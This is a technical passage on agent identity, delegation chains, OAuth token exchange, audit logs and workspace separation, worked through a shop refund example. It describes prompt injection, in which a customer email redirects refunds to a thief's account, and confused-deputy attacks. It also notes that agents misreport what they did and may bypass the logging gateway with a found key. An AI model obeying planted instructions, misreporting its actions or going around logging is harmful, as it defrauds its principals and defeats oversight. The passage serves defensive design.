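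However, a DID shows only that somebody controls a key. In Ramil and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost, so their framework separately links each agent to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues reject blockchains partly because these systems typically aim to work anonymously and without governments, whereas an A-corp exists to make a known owner answerable to the law. They would use ordinary certificates and a state registry instead.

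Within one company, DIDs add complexity without solving any problem that an internal issuer can't. The shop and the payment company don't need them either, because their contract can specify whose certificates each accepts. The case for DIDs is stronger in open markets where agents deal with strangers, but someone still has to vouch for the people who control the keys.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

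The easier it is to trace agents to people, the more the agents' activity reveals about those people. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions contain far more personal information than the visits would. If several services can recognise the same agent, or link several agents to one user, they can combine what each has learned. Flanagan also points out that a service often doesn't need the user's name, because it can check that an agent has authority to act without knowing who gave it.

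Arbel and colleagues respond by comparing the arrangement to credit cards. A shop can check that a card is valid, but the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless a legal process requires disclosure. An agent would likewise present its A-corp's credential without revealing the owner in ordinary dealings. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper, which require owners to disclose themselves when they form an A-corp and describe A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans. It also doesn't address Flanagan's main worry, that if an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, services can build a profile around it long before they learn the owner's name.

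It is better to give an agent a different identifier for each service and let only the issuer link them. Investigators could still find the responsible person through the issuer, although the issuer would then hold a sensitive record that someone could steal or misuse. Using separate identifiers matters when a customer's personal assistant asks for a refund, because the shop may need to know that the assistant can act for the buyer of order 4417, but not what else it has been doing. It hardly matters for the shop's own refund agents, since they act for a company and their owner's name can stay in the shop's register.

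### A genuine agent with someone else's instructions

An agent can prove who it is and still be doing what an attacker wants. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its principal. For example, a customer's email to A might include a line saying that the shop now sends refunds to a new bank account. If A acts on this, it will issue an instruction to pay the thief's account. That instruction will pass every identity check because it has a valid certificate and comes from the right machine and software.

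Checking A's identity more often wouldn't help, since A hasn't changed and even a fingerprint of its model would match. SpruceID, an identity company that commented on NIST's plans, argues that even when an injection succeeds, limits on an agent's permissions can contain the damage and attribution can trace the action to a responsible party. If the shop's gateway lets A refund only the card that paid for the order, the thief's account receives nothing. The shop could use A's identity to determine whose instruction to block and which instance to stop, but it would need a record of what A had read to find the email that contained the injection.

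## Passing authority from one agent to another

A certificate can prove that instance B sent a refund instruction, but not who requested the refund. Suppose the shop adds a coordinating agent to direct A and B. Petra, who runs customer service, asks the coordinator to deal with the day's complaints, and the coordinator hands one to B. The gateway's log shows that B sent the refund instruction, but it would look the same if the coordinator had acted on a forged message instead of Petra's request.

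Petra, the coordinator and B form a delegation chain, the sequence of principals and agents through which authority for an action passed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a service should check whose authority an agent is using, for what task and through which chain. A valid credential doesn't establish any of these. Encrypted connections don't help much either, because they prove identity only between directly connected parties. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the original caller is invisible beyond the first connection.

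### Acting as the user or for the user

The simplest way to give B some of Petra's authority is to let B appear to be Petra. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls this impersonation. The alternative is to name both Petra and B, which it calls delegation. In both cases the agent presents a token, which is a piece of data, usually signed, that shows what its holder may do.

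An impersonation token can be limited to one service, ten minutes or a single use, but it still identifies the caller only as Petra. A delegation token identifies both Petra, whose rights are in use, and B, which is using them.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and calls for delegation instead. Delegation adds the agent's name to the token, but this helps only if the receiving service uses it. If the refund service logs only the user's name, a delegation token leaves the same entry as an impersonation token.

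### Exchanging one token for another

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens. Jones and colleagues define a request that lets a program exchange one token for another. The shop could use it as follows.

1. Petra signs in and receives a token. An optional field in it, "may_act", names the coordinator as a party that may act for her.
2. The coordinator sends the authorisation server two tokens, Petra's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to use and which permissions it wants.
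3. The server validates both tokens, checks the coordinator against "may_act", and applies the shop's policy. It should also make the coordinator prove its identity. Otherwise, anyone who stole Petra's token could trade it for others.
4. The server returns a new token with an expiry time. If the permissions differ from those the coordinator requested, the response has to list them.

If the coordinator sends only Petra's token, delegation is impossible because the server has no second party to name in the new token. Sending a token for each party doesn't guarantee delegation, since the server's policy determines whether the new token names both.

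B then goes through the same exchange with a token from the coordinator, and ends up with something like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796897100,
  "sub": "petra@shop.example",
  "scope": "refund",
  "refund_limit_eur": 100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent-b",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinator-1"
    }
  }
}
```

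The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the time it expires, in seconds since 1970. The first "sub" identifies the user. The outer "act" identifies the agent now acting, and the "act" inside it identifies the agent before that. A longer chain would have more nested "act" fields, with the earliest agent in the innermost one.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are "informational only". If the shop discovers that somebody has taken over coordinator-1, it therefore can't rely on the refund service to reject tokens that list coordinator-1 as an earlier actor. It has to stop the authorisation server from issuing such tokens and deal separately with those already issued.

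### From 500 euros to 100

Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, as it moves along the chain. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. If $P_k$ is the set of actions permitted after $k$ handovers, the rule is

$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots$$

Suppose Petra may refund up to 500 euros per order and gives the coordinator the same limit. The coordinator assigns B a complaint about a broken lamp, which should cost less than 100 euros to settle. If the coordinator also gave B its own token, B could refund up to 500 euros. Instead, the coordinator obtains a token with a limit of 100 euros that names B in "may_act" and is accepted only by the authorisation server. B can't use this token to pay anyone, but can exchange it for the one above.

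B reads the complaint, decides that the customer is owed 150 euros for the lamp and a damaged table, and sends the instruction to the refund service. The service checks the token's signature, address and expiry time, and confirms from B's certificate that B is the sender. It then refuses the refund because 150 euros exceeds the token's limit of 100. Petra's limit of 500 makes no difference, because B never received that much authority.

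The refusal comes from ordinary software. If the limit were only in B's written instructions, an email with a convincing story might lead the model to ignore it.

B can report the refusal to the coordinator, which may obtain a new token for 150. That is reasonable if the coordinator checks the table first, but if it approves every increase, the limit of 100 protects nothing. The shop could instead send such requests to Petra's phone through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets a user approve a request on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents, and South expects people who face thousands of requests to approve them by reflex. It seems better to reserve phone approval for the few refunds above the coordinator's own limit.

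The standard has no field for an amount of money, so the shop in this example defines its own, "refund_limit_eur", and the refund service must be able to interpret it. The standard also doesn't require the authorisation server to keep a new limit below the old one, so the shop must write that rule into the server's policy.

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total either. B could make six refunds of 100 euros on the same order and exceed Petra's 500-euro limit. The token doesn't change when B uses it, so the refund service has to keep a running total for each order, including refunds made by other agents acting for Petra.

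### The confused deputy

Giving agent B a narrow token does little good if B can ask a more powerful agent to make a payment that the token doesn't allow. The more powerful agent is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its broad rights by someone who lacks them.

Suppose the shop also has a chat assistant that can look up orders but can't pay refunds. A customer falsely tells it that a parcel never arrived. The assistant forwards this to the coordinator as a refund request, and the coordinator pays it using its own permanent permission. The refund service accepts the payment because the coordinator's credential is valid and the amount is within its limit, even though neither the customer nor the assistant had the right to make that payment.

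The coordinator could avoid this by using only the authority that comes with each request. It would have to exchange the chat assistant's token, and the server would refuse because that token doesn't include permission to pay refunds. This works only if the coordinator doesn't also keep a permanent permission to pay.

Connections to tools can reintroduce the problem. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software and data. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent which has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a further check. The tools share the server's rights, so harmless-looking input to one of them may trigger a far more sensitive action. A tool call also carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. Even if the shop exchanges tokens correctly at every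 step, it could lose the benefit when an agent finally calls a tool.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow text from an untrusted source. For example, a customer's email could make B send a refund to a thief's account. Exchanging tokens helps less against this attack because B is still acting for Petra through the coordinator, so the chain is genuine, and the 100-euro limit only caps the loss.

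Surapani and colleagues propose tracing, for every tool call, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the action came from. A check could then refuse to let a customer's email change payment details, even when the agent has permission to pay. This is sensible in principle but hard to do well because, although software can record every message an agent has read, it can't easily tell which sentence led the model to choose an account number. Surapani and colleagues themselves list enforcement at the moment of the tool call among the main unresolved gaps.

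### The third and fourth hop

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well but doesn't cover longer chains. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a human. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries a chain that others can verify cryptographically, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions from one hop to the next.

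The nested "act" fields don't solve the first problem because they only list names. Suppose B delegates to an agent that checks deliveries, and that agent delegates to another that prepares payments. If a badly configured server raises the limit at the last step, the fields won't show the change.

| Hop | Agent that receives authority | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | 500 euros |
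| 2 | B | 100 euros |
| 3 | Delivery checker | 100 euros |
| 4 | Payment preparer | 250 euros |

The final token names Petra and all four agents, and sets a limit of 250 euros. The refund service can't detect that B had only 100 euros to pass on, because an "act" field identifies an actor but doesn't list its permissions. The earlier agents also haven't signed their entries, so the service relies on the server that issued the last token to copy the chain correctly.

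The gap is much smaller for a shop with one authorisation server. The server receives the third token before issuing the fourth, so it can refuse to issue one that exceeds the third's limit. The shop can test this by requesting a token that exceeds the limit and checking that the server refuses. South likewise finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well inside a single trust domain, where everything relies on the same authority, provided agents act while the user is present.

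Chains inside one company can still break where a hop doesn't use OAuth. In a reply on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on combining hops that use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. South reports that MCP servers often rely on custom code to log in to the services behind them. If such a server logs in with its own key, the service can identify only the server, even if the agents earlier in the chain exchanged their tokens carefully.

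South describes another case that doesn't fit a chain starting with one user. An agent in a group chat may work for several people with different permissions, and no popular protocol supports such a shared agent. If Petra may refund up to 500 euros and a trainee in the same chat only 50, the shop needs a rule for whose limit applies. The safe choice is to use the authority of whoever made the request, but it may be unclear who that is when the request emerged from a discussion.

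### Taking authority back

Revoking B's own certificate stops B, but other agents may also hold Petra's authority. Suppose she moves to another department at ten o'clock and an administrator revokes her token. The tokens that agents obtained in exchange for it may keep working. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. An implementation can extend the revocation to the new token, but the protocol doesn't generally do so.

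The delay can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose each token lasts for a time $T$ from the moment of issue, and the server checks only the token that an agent presents. An agent could exchange its token just before it expires, and the next agent could do the same. After $n$ exchanges, Petra's authority could outlast the revocation by as much as

$$t_{\max} = nT$$

With one-hour tokens and three exchanges, agents could still be paying refunds in Petra's name almost three hours later. If the server never lets a new token expire later than the one it came from, their authority ends by the time Petra's original token would have expired. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay further, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute.

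Short-lived tokens suit refunds, which take seconds, better than tasks that run overnight. For overnight tasks, the server can issue a refresh token, which lets an agent obtain new access after the user's session has ended. The shop then needs a record of which tokens came from Petra's token so that it can cancel them all. A token vault may be simpler. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that stores the real credentials and gives agents only references to them, so the shop can cut off an agent by cancelling its reference. But every refund then depends on the vault, which also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

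### When the chain leaves the company

The payment company has less information than the shop's own refund service. It has to decide whether to trust the shop's authorisation server, what the fields in the token mean, and whether the delegation chain is accurate. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a service usually can't decide any of these things for an agent from another organisation. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, a draft from August 2026, starts from the same problem. In the general case, the two organisations have no agreement covering the interaction, and often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later hop from having more authority than an earlier one.

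The shop and the payment company are better placed because they have a contract, which can specify whose signatures count, what the limit means and how quickly each side must act on a revocation. The payment company still can't verify what happened between Petra, the coordinator and B, but it may not need to if the contract makes the shop responsible for every instruction with a valid signature. The standard also allows a token to carry a pseudonym instead of Petra's name.

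A customer's personal assistant is harder to deal with, since it may come from a provider the shop has never heard of. One draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), lets an organisation's identity provider (the service that signs people in) issue an assertion that can be used in another system. The assertion names both the person and the agent, so the agent can receive less access than the person has. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) reports that the software company Traefik Labs has tested such an exchange with two identity products. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and even when the exchange succeeds, the receiving system must still trust the identity provider.

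### What the IETF has settled

Token exchange has been a published standard since January 2020, but most work specifically on agents is at a much earlier stage. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and discussion of a draft at the IETF doesn't mean the IETF has accepted it. Flanagan (2026) makes this point in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* about the online meetings that the OAuth working group held in September and planned for October. The group was examining whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

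Another working group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), deals with identities for running programs. One draft submitted to it, AIMS, would tie an agent's credential to its human or organisational owner and require a fresh signature for each request to protect against stolen tokens. The draft's security section still read "TODO Security" in April, according to Otsuka and colleagues. They also report that the company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, so parts of this work can be used before the rest is finished.

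The two groups met jointly at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan, who followed the sessions, says it is still an open question what a service needs to know about a sub-agent, meaning an agent that another agent has created. Flanagan expects deciding what information to pass along to be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to carry it.

The same meeting had a session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), a proposed working group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had asked for a session on agents that act across several services and administrative domains, but the IETF declined the request in July. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the action. In a mailing-list discussion, *New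 draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati objected that the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with WIMSE and OAuth. The IETF's November agenda gave half an hour to the group's possible scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions.

| Work | Status around the November meeting |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard |
| ID-JAG | Draft, with some products already using it |
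| AIMS | Individual draft, unfinished in April |
| *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* | Draft |
| *Agent Auditing Architecture* | Draft |
| AUDIT | Proposed working group |

NIST is still looking for baseline requirements for establishing delegation, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

A company that wants to deploy now can use the published standard for a short chain of agents under its own authorisation server, adding its own rule that no agent may widen the limits it was given. It has much less to rely on if its agents can recruit agents from other companies. In that case, a contract with each company will probably protect it better than any of the draft standards.

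## Keeping a record that shows who did what

B's token names Petra, the coordinator and B, but it soon expires, and the refund service doesn't need to keep it. If a customer disputes the refund a month later, the shop can find out who authorised it only if some part of the system copied those names into a lasting record at the time.

### What one entry needs

Each entry should describe one action, such as a payment or a change to the ledger, in enough detail for a stranger to work out what happened. If B had paid the refund for order 4417 under its own identity, the entry could look like this:

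| Field | Entry for B's payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | refund-agent-b | Which running copy acted |
| Principal | petra@shop.example | On whose behalf |
| Delegation chain | Petra, coordinator-1, refund-agent-b | How B obtained the authority |
| Tool | Refund service, "pay" | What kind of action it was |
| Inputs | Order 4417, 80 euros, original card | What exactly B requested |
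| Object and version read | Ledger line 4417, version 12 | What information B had |
| Object changed | Shop's account with the payment company | Where to check or reverse it |
| Result | Accepted, with a payment reference | Whether it took effect |

The version each instance read is probably the easiest field to forget. Suppose the ledger gives a line a new version number whenever it changes. Both instances read version 12, then A's entry creates version 13 and B's creates version 14. If the record shows that B had read version 12 when it replaced version 13, the bookkeeper can see that B was working from an outdated version without interpreting B's reasoning.

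Surapani and colleagues would also record the limits on the delegated authority, the session, and the origin of the content behind the action.

A log can include every action and still be of little use if its entries lack necessary fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how many relevant actions appear in a record and how many necessary fields each entry preserves. It also shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if Petra must approve refunds above 300 euros and no entry has a field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents followed the rule.

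Refusals, retries and approvals belong in the record too. Suppose the refund service refuses B's request for 150 euros, and B then pays 100 euros and 50 euros separately. If the record omits the refusal, the payments look like two ordinary refunds.

### Why the agent shouldn't write the record

Agents often misreport what they have done, and an agent following a thief's instructions may do so on purpose. It is better for the shop's gateway to write the record, because it can copy the instance's name from the certificate, the delegation chain from the token and the inputs from the request without relying on the model. The agent's own explanation may still be worth keeping in a separate field that marks it as a claim.

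*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents as they run, likewise has the running system produce the audit trail rather than leaving investigators to reconstruct it later. The design builds on an old security idea called the reference monitor, a small, tamperproof component that every request has to pass through. The log is incomplete if any request bypasses this component. If A finds the payment company's key in a configuration file and uses it directly, the gateway's log will not record the payment or show that anything is missing. The shop can catch this only by comparing the log with the payment company's statement.

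The receiving system is a better source for the result than the gateway. If the connection drops after the gateway forwards B's instruction, the gateway has no record of whether the payment went through, but the payment company does. The gateway should therefore write one entry before forwarding a request and another when the reply arrives. The bookkeeper should then check any request without a reply.

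None of this has to slow the agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that checks and records tool calls, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis comes from the same research group, so an independent measurement would be more convincing. Aegis was also more reliable at recording which agent made a call than at recording the chain of agents before it, so the shop would have to make sure its own gateway copies the whole chain from the token.

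B may rely on only some of what it reads, and even a good gateway can't record which parts. Investigators therefore have to infer how the steps of a run depended on each other, as Nian and colleagues point out.

### Chaining the entries together

An employee who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log afterwards. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data. Changing the data changes the code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same code. If $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of each entry is

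$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

The gateway builds the chain as follows.

1. It writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, includes the first entry's hash in it, and calculates a new hash from both.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on the whole log up to that point.
4. Every few minutes, it signs the latest hash and sends it to someone who can't edit the log, such as the shop's outside auditor.

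Suppose the employee changes the second entry from 80 euros to 8. The entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the third entry. The employee could make the chain consistent again by recalculating that hash and all the later ones, but the chain still wouldn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor can also use the copy to check whether entries have been removed from the end, which the chain alone wouldn't show.

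Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Only the signed level lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

A signed chain proves that the entries haven't changed since the gateway signed them, but not that they were true. If an administrator gave A and B the same certificate name by mistake, the first entry would be false and the chain would preserve it. Signing an old log doesn't show whether anyone altered it before it was signed, so a shop that starts signing after an incident does little to protect the evidence of that incident.

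A complete record may also hold more personal data than the shop is allowed to keep, and deleting an entry would break the chain. If the shop stored customers' messages elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log, it could delete a message without breaking the chain.

### Which change came first

A hash chain shows the sequence of entries within one log. Order 4417 involves several logs on different machines, and merging them by timestamp is unreliable because no two clocks agree exactly. If each clock may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, timestamps from two machines show which entry came first only when they differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, two payments recorded 60 milliseconds apart on different machines could have happened in either order.

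Perfect clocks would still leave out what matters most for this case, which is whether B could have taken A's payment into account. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a more useful kind of order in 1978. One event "happened before" another if any of these rules connects them:

- Both took place in the same process (here, the same agent instance), and one came first.
- One is the sending of a message, and the other is its receipt.
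- A sequence of such steps leads from one to the other.

Two events are concurrent if the rules don't connect them in either direction. They may be minutes apart, but neither could have influenced the other through any recorded channel.

Vector clocks can test for this. Each participant keeps a list with one count for every participant and adds one to its own count at each event. It attaches the list to every message it sends. The recipient compares the attached list with its own, keeps the higher value for each count, and then adds one to its own count. The software around the agents should maintain these lists, not the models.

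Suppose the coordinator fails to notice that the email and the chat both concern order 4417, and sends them to different agents.

| Event | Coordinator's count | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator sends the email to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinator sends the chat to B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A receives the email | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B receives the chat | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A sends its change to the ledger | 1 | 2 | 0 |
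| B sends its change to the ledger | 2 | 0 | 2 |

One event happened before another only if none of its counts is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. A's change has the higher count for A (2 against 0) and B's has the higher count for B, so neither happened before the other and the changes are concurrent. The ledger applies them one after the other, but the order determines only which entry survives.

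Suppose A had messaged B before B made its change. A's list would be (1, 3, 0) when it sent the message, and B's would be (2, 3, 2) when it received the message and (2, 3, 3) when it changed the ledger. A's change, at (1, 2, 0), would have happened before B's. If the message had mentioned the refund, B would have had no good reason to pay again.

Vector clocks work only for channels that the software tracks. If A had left B a note on a shared drive and the software didn't count it as a message, the changes would wrongly appear concurrent. Each clock also needs a count for every instance, so fifty refund agents need fifty counts. For a single ledger, version numbers are simpler and reveal most of the same problems. Vector clocks make more sense when agents pass work to each other through several systems and no single system holds every version.

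### How many actions remain traceable

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record preserves the chain from the component that carried out an action back to the person or organisation that started it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover, counting back from the component that acted and stopping at the first gap.

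Small losses add up along a chain. If each link is preserved in the log 98% of the time and losses are independent, the share of fully traceable actions in chains of $n$ links is $0.98^n$.

| Links in the chain | Fully traceable | Not fully traceable, per 1,000 actions | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 20 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 59 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 96 | 4.71 |

An average depth of 2.88 out of 3 looks almost perfect, yet about one action in seventeen can't be traced to its origin.

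Real losses are seldom independent, because an outage can remove several links at once. With three links, 98% of actions would remain traceable if the losses always affected the same actions, and 94% would if the losses never overlapped. Assuming independence therefore gives an average close to the worst case. But outages concentrate the losses in one period, which may well be when something else has gone wrong.

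The shop can avoid most of this by writing the whole chain into every entry, as in the table for B's payment, so that investigators don't have to assemble it from separate logs. An action can then be traced if its entry survives, however long the chain. To measure completeness, the shop could send test requests whose chains it already knows and check how many it can trace from the log alone.

Working out which agent did what is much harder without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal for each agent in the words that agent generates. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, though the methods they compared it with reached at most about 4%. The signal also has to be in place before the agents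 write anything.

### Who acted, what went wrong and who is answerable

Suppose a customer writes that her table arrived but her lamp didn't. The coordinator summarises this as a missing table, and B refunds the table. A bookkeeper may want to find out which instance issued the refund, which earlier step caused the mistake, and who is answerable for it.

A good record shows that instance B made the payment. It also contains the customer's email and the coordinator's summary, but someone has to compare the two to find that the mistake began with the summary. If the shop blamed B because its name is on the payment, the shop would fix the wrong agent.

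Neither agent can answer for the mistake in the way a person or company can. The customer will expect the shop to put it right. Within the shop, the person responsible might be Petra, if her job includes checking summaries, or whoever decided that the summaries didn't need checking. The delegation chain helps identify who may have been responsible, but contracts and job descriptions set out each person's duties.

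Nian and colleagues call their measures "responsibility attribution", a name that could mislead. An auditor who recovers the complete chain from B through the coordinator to Petra learns how authority reached B, but may still not know that the summary was wrong.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Reading logs to find the cause of a failure is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering questions that required work such as web searches and file handling. One system, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and an algorithm assembled the rest.

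Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours annotating the failures. They looked for the decisive error, which was the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the tasks to check, so the annotations are careful judgements about what would have happened.

The researchers then tried three ways of using a model as investigator: having it read the whole log, go through the log step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log and choose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent and was right 53.5% of the time, but on the algorithm-generated systems it was worse than random guessing at finding the step. The best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs,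 all three methods almost never found the step.

Later results are much better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the investigator didn't have the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method in each column | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
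| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| BLADE | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt, smaller test set | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The figures for EMFA come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). EMFA works backwards from the failure, looks for errors that spread and for agents stuck in loops, and uses a model to assess whether correcting each suspect step would have made the task succeed.

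*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has the highest step accuracy in the table on algorithm-generated systems. Where one step uses information from another, it checks whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully. In one example, a program correctly found that the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer. Tracing that answer to its source would lead to the program, which made no mistake. The check raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs where Guo and colleagues tested it. Information about which steps were connected gave mixed results on its own.

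The results for Claude Opus 5 come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that much of the progress comes simply from newer models, but the percentages imply a test set of only about 28 hand-built logs. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on the hand-built steps, which differs from Claude Opus 5's score by one log.

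BLADE does far better on another benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one controlled error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. On the Magentic-One runs that Guo and colleagues took from this benchmark, BLADE found the right step 80.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for natural failures of the same system. The inserted errors may be easier to spot, and each run has a known cause. Many of the natural logs are also very long. The lower figure is the safer guide for a company investigating its own incidents.

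Models are right about one time in three on the hardest logs, so a model's answer is a suggestion about where to look first, and nobody should penalise a supplier or an employee because of it. Using a model can be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost $1.90 for all 1,228 failures in their tests. Models may also be more useful for finding patterns than for explaining individual failures. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite getting many individual cases wrong.

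### When no single agent caused the outcome

These benchmarks don't help much with order 4417, because Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, and A and B acted concurrently. Withholding either payment would have prevented the failure, since the customer would then have received only one refund. Choosing the earliest payment would attribute the failure to A, even though A had accurate information and the refund it paid was due. The definition also requires a mistake, and arguably neither agent made one.

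*DeFA* (2026) notes that even some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) says the usual search for one agent and one step could be extended to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes.

When components cause an outcome jointly, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with part of a graph, in which a link means that one component's output influenced another's action. Besanson proposes trace trees to stop attribution from weakening as work passes between agents. A tree can show that the coordinator gave work to both A and B. But the two branches together caused the double refund, so a graph that includes the ledger and the payment company's account describes the refund better.

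In that graph, links run from the ledger to both agents and from both agents to the payment company's account, but none runs from A's payment to B's decision. The shop should therefore look for the fault in its own arrangements, which let two agents pay for the same order without either being told about the other's payment. Whoever approved those arrangements is accountable for them, even if every agent did its job.

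## Separating the agents' workspaces

A and B could both pay for order 4417 because they worked from the same ledger. Separate workspaces prevent only some problems of this kind, so the shop should first list what its agents share. Suppose the shop also has two coding agents, C and D, that maintain its refund software.

### An inventory of shared state

C and D keep their code in git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of saved versions called commits. Git's index lists the changes that will go into the next commit, and agents that share an index can mix up their work. In *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, Rajiv describes adding two files to a project and committing them while two other agents were working there. The commit also included 32 deletions that those agents had put in the index as part of unfinished work. Nothing was lost,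 but only because the deleted content already had a replacement.

For each kind of shared state, the shop has to name the authoritative copy and decide who may change it. These are reasonable answers for the shop:

| Shared state | What can go wrong | Authoritative copy | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | An agent overwrites another's edit | Main branch of the project | Whoever merges finished work |
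| Version-control index | A commit includes another agent's unfinished changes | None, since each agent should have its own | The agent that uses it |
| Databases | An agent replaces an entry it hasn't read | Ledger, for what customers are owed | The refund service, at a named agent's request |
| Secrets, such as keys | One leaked key opens everything | The shop's store of secrets | An administrator |
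| Agent memory | An agent relies on another's outdated note | The record that the note describes | The note's author, or a reviewer if others use it |
| Caches (temporary copies kept for speed) | An agent reads an old value | The source of the copy | The software that fills the cache |
| Message channels | Two agents take the same request | The coordinator's list of assignments | The coordinator |
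| Outside services | The same payment happens twice | Payment company's account, for money that has left | The gateway, for a named agent |

Memory and caches should never be authoritative because they hold copies, which can be out of date.

The agents' working rules may also need to be stored separately. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of coding agents, keeps learned rules apart from both the agents' private memories and their shared work. If the team has agreed that someone must review changes to shared code, that rule still applies when a new agent takes over as reviewer.

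### What each kind of separation leaves shared

Giving agents separate conversations doesn't separate their files. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, an agent can start helpers that each have their own conversation but edit the same files. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that on randomly chosen tasks these helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as one agent. The shop should have a good reason for running C and D in parallel before it sets up separate workspaces for them.

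| Means | What it separates | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directories | Files, as long as the agents stay in their own | The rest of the machine |
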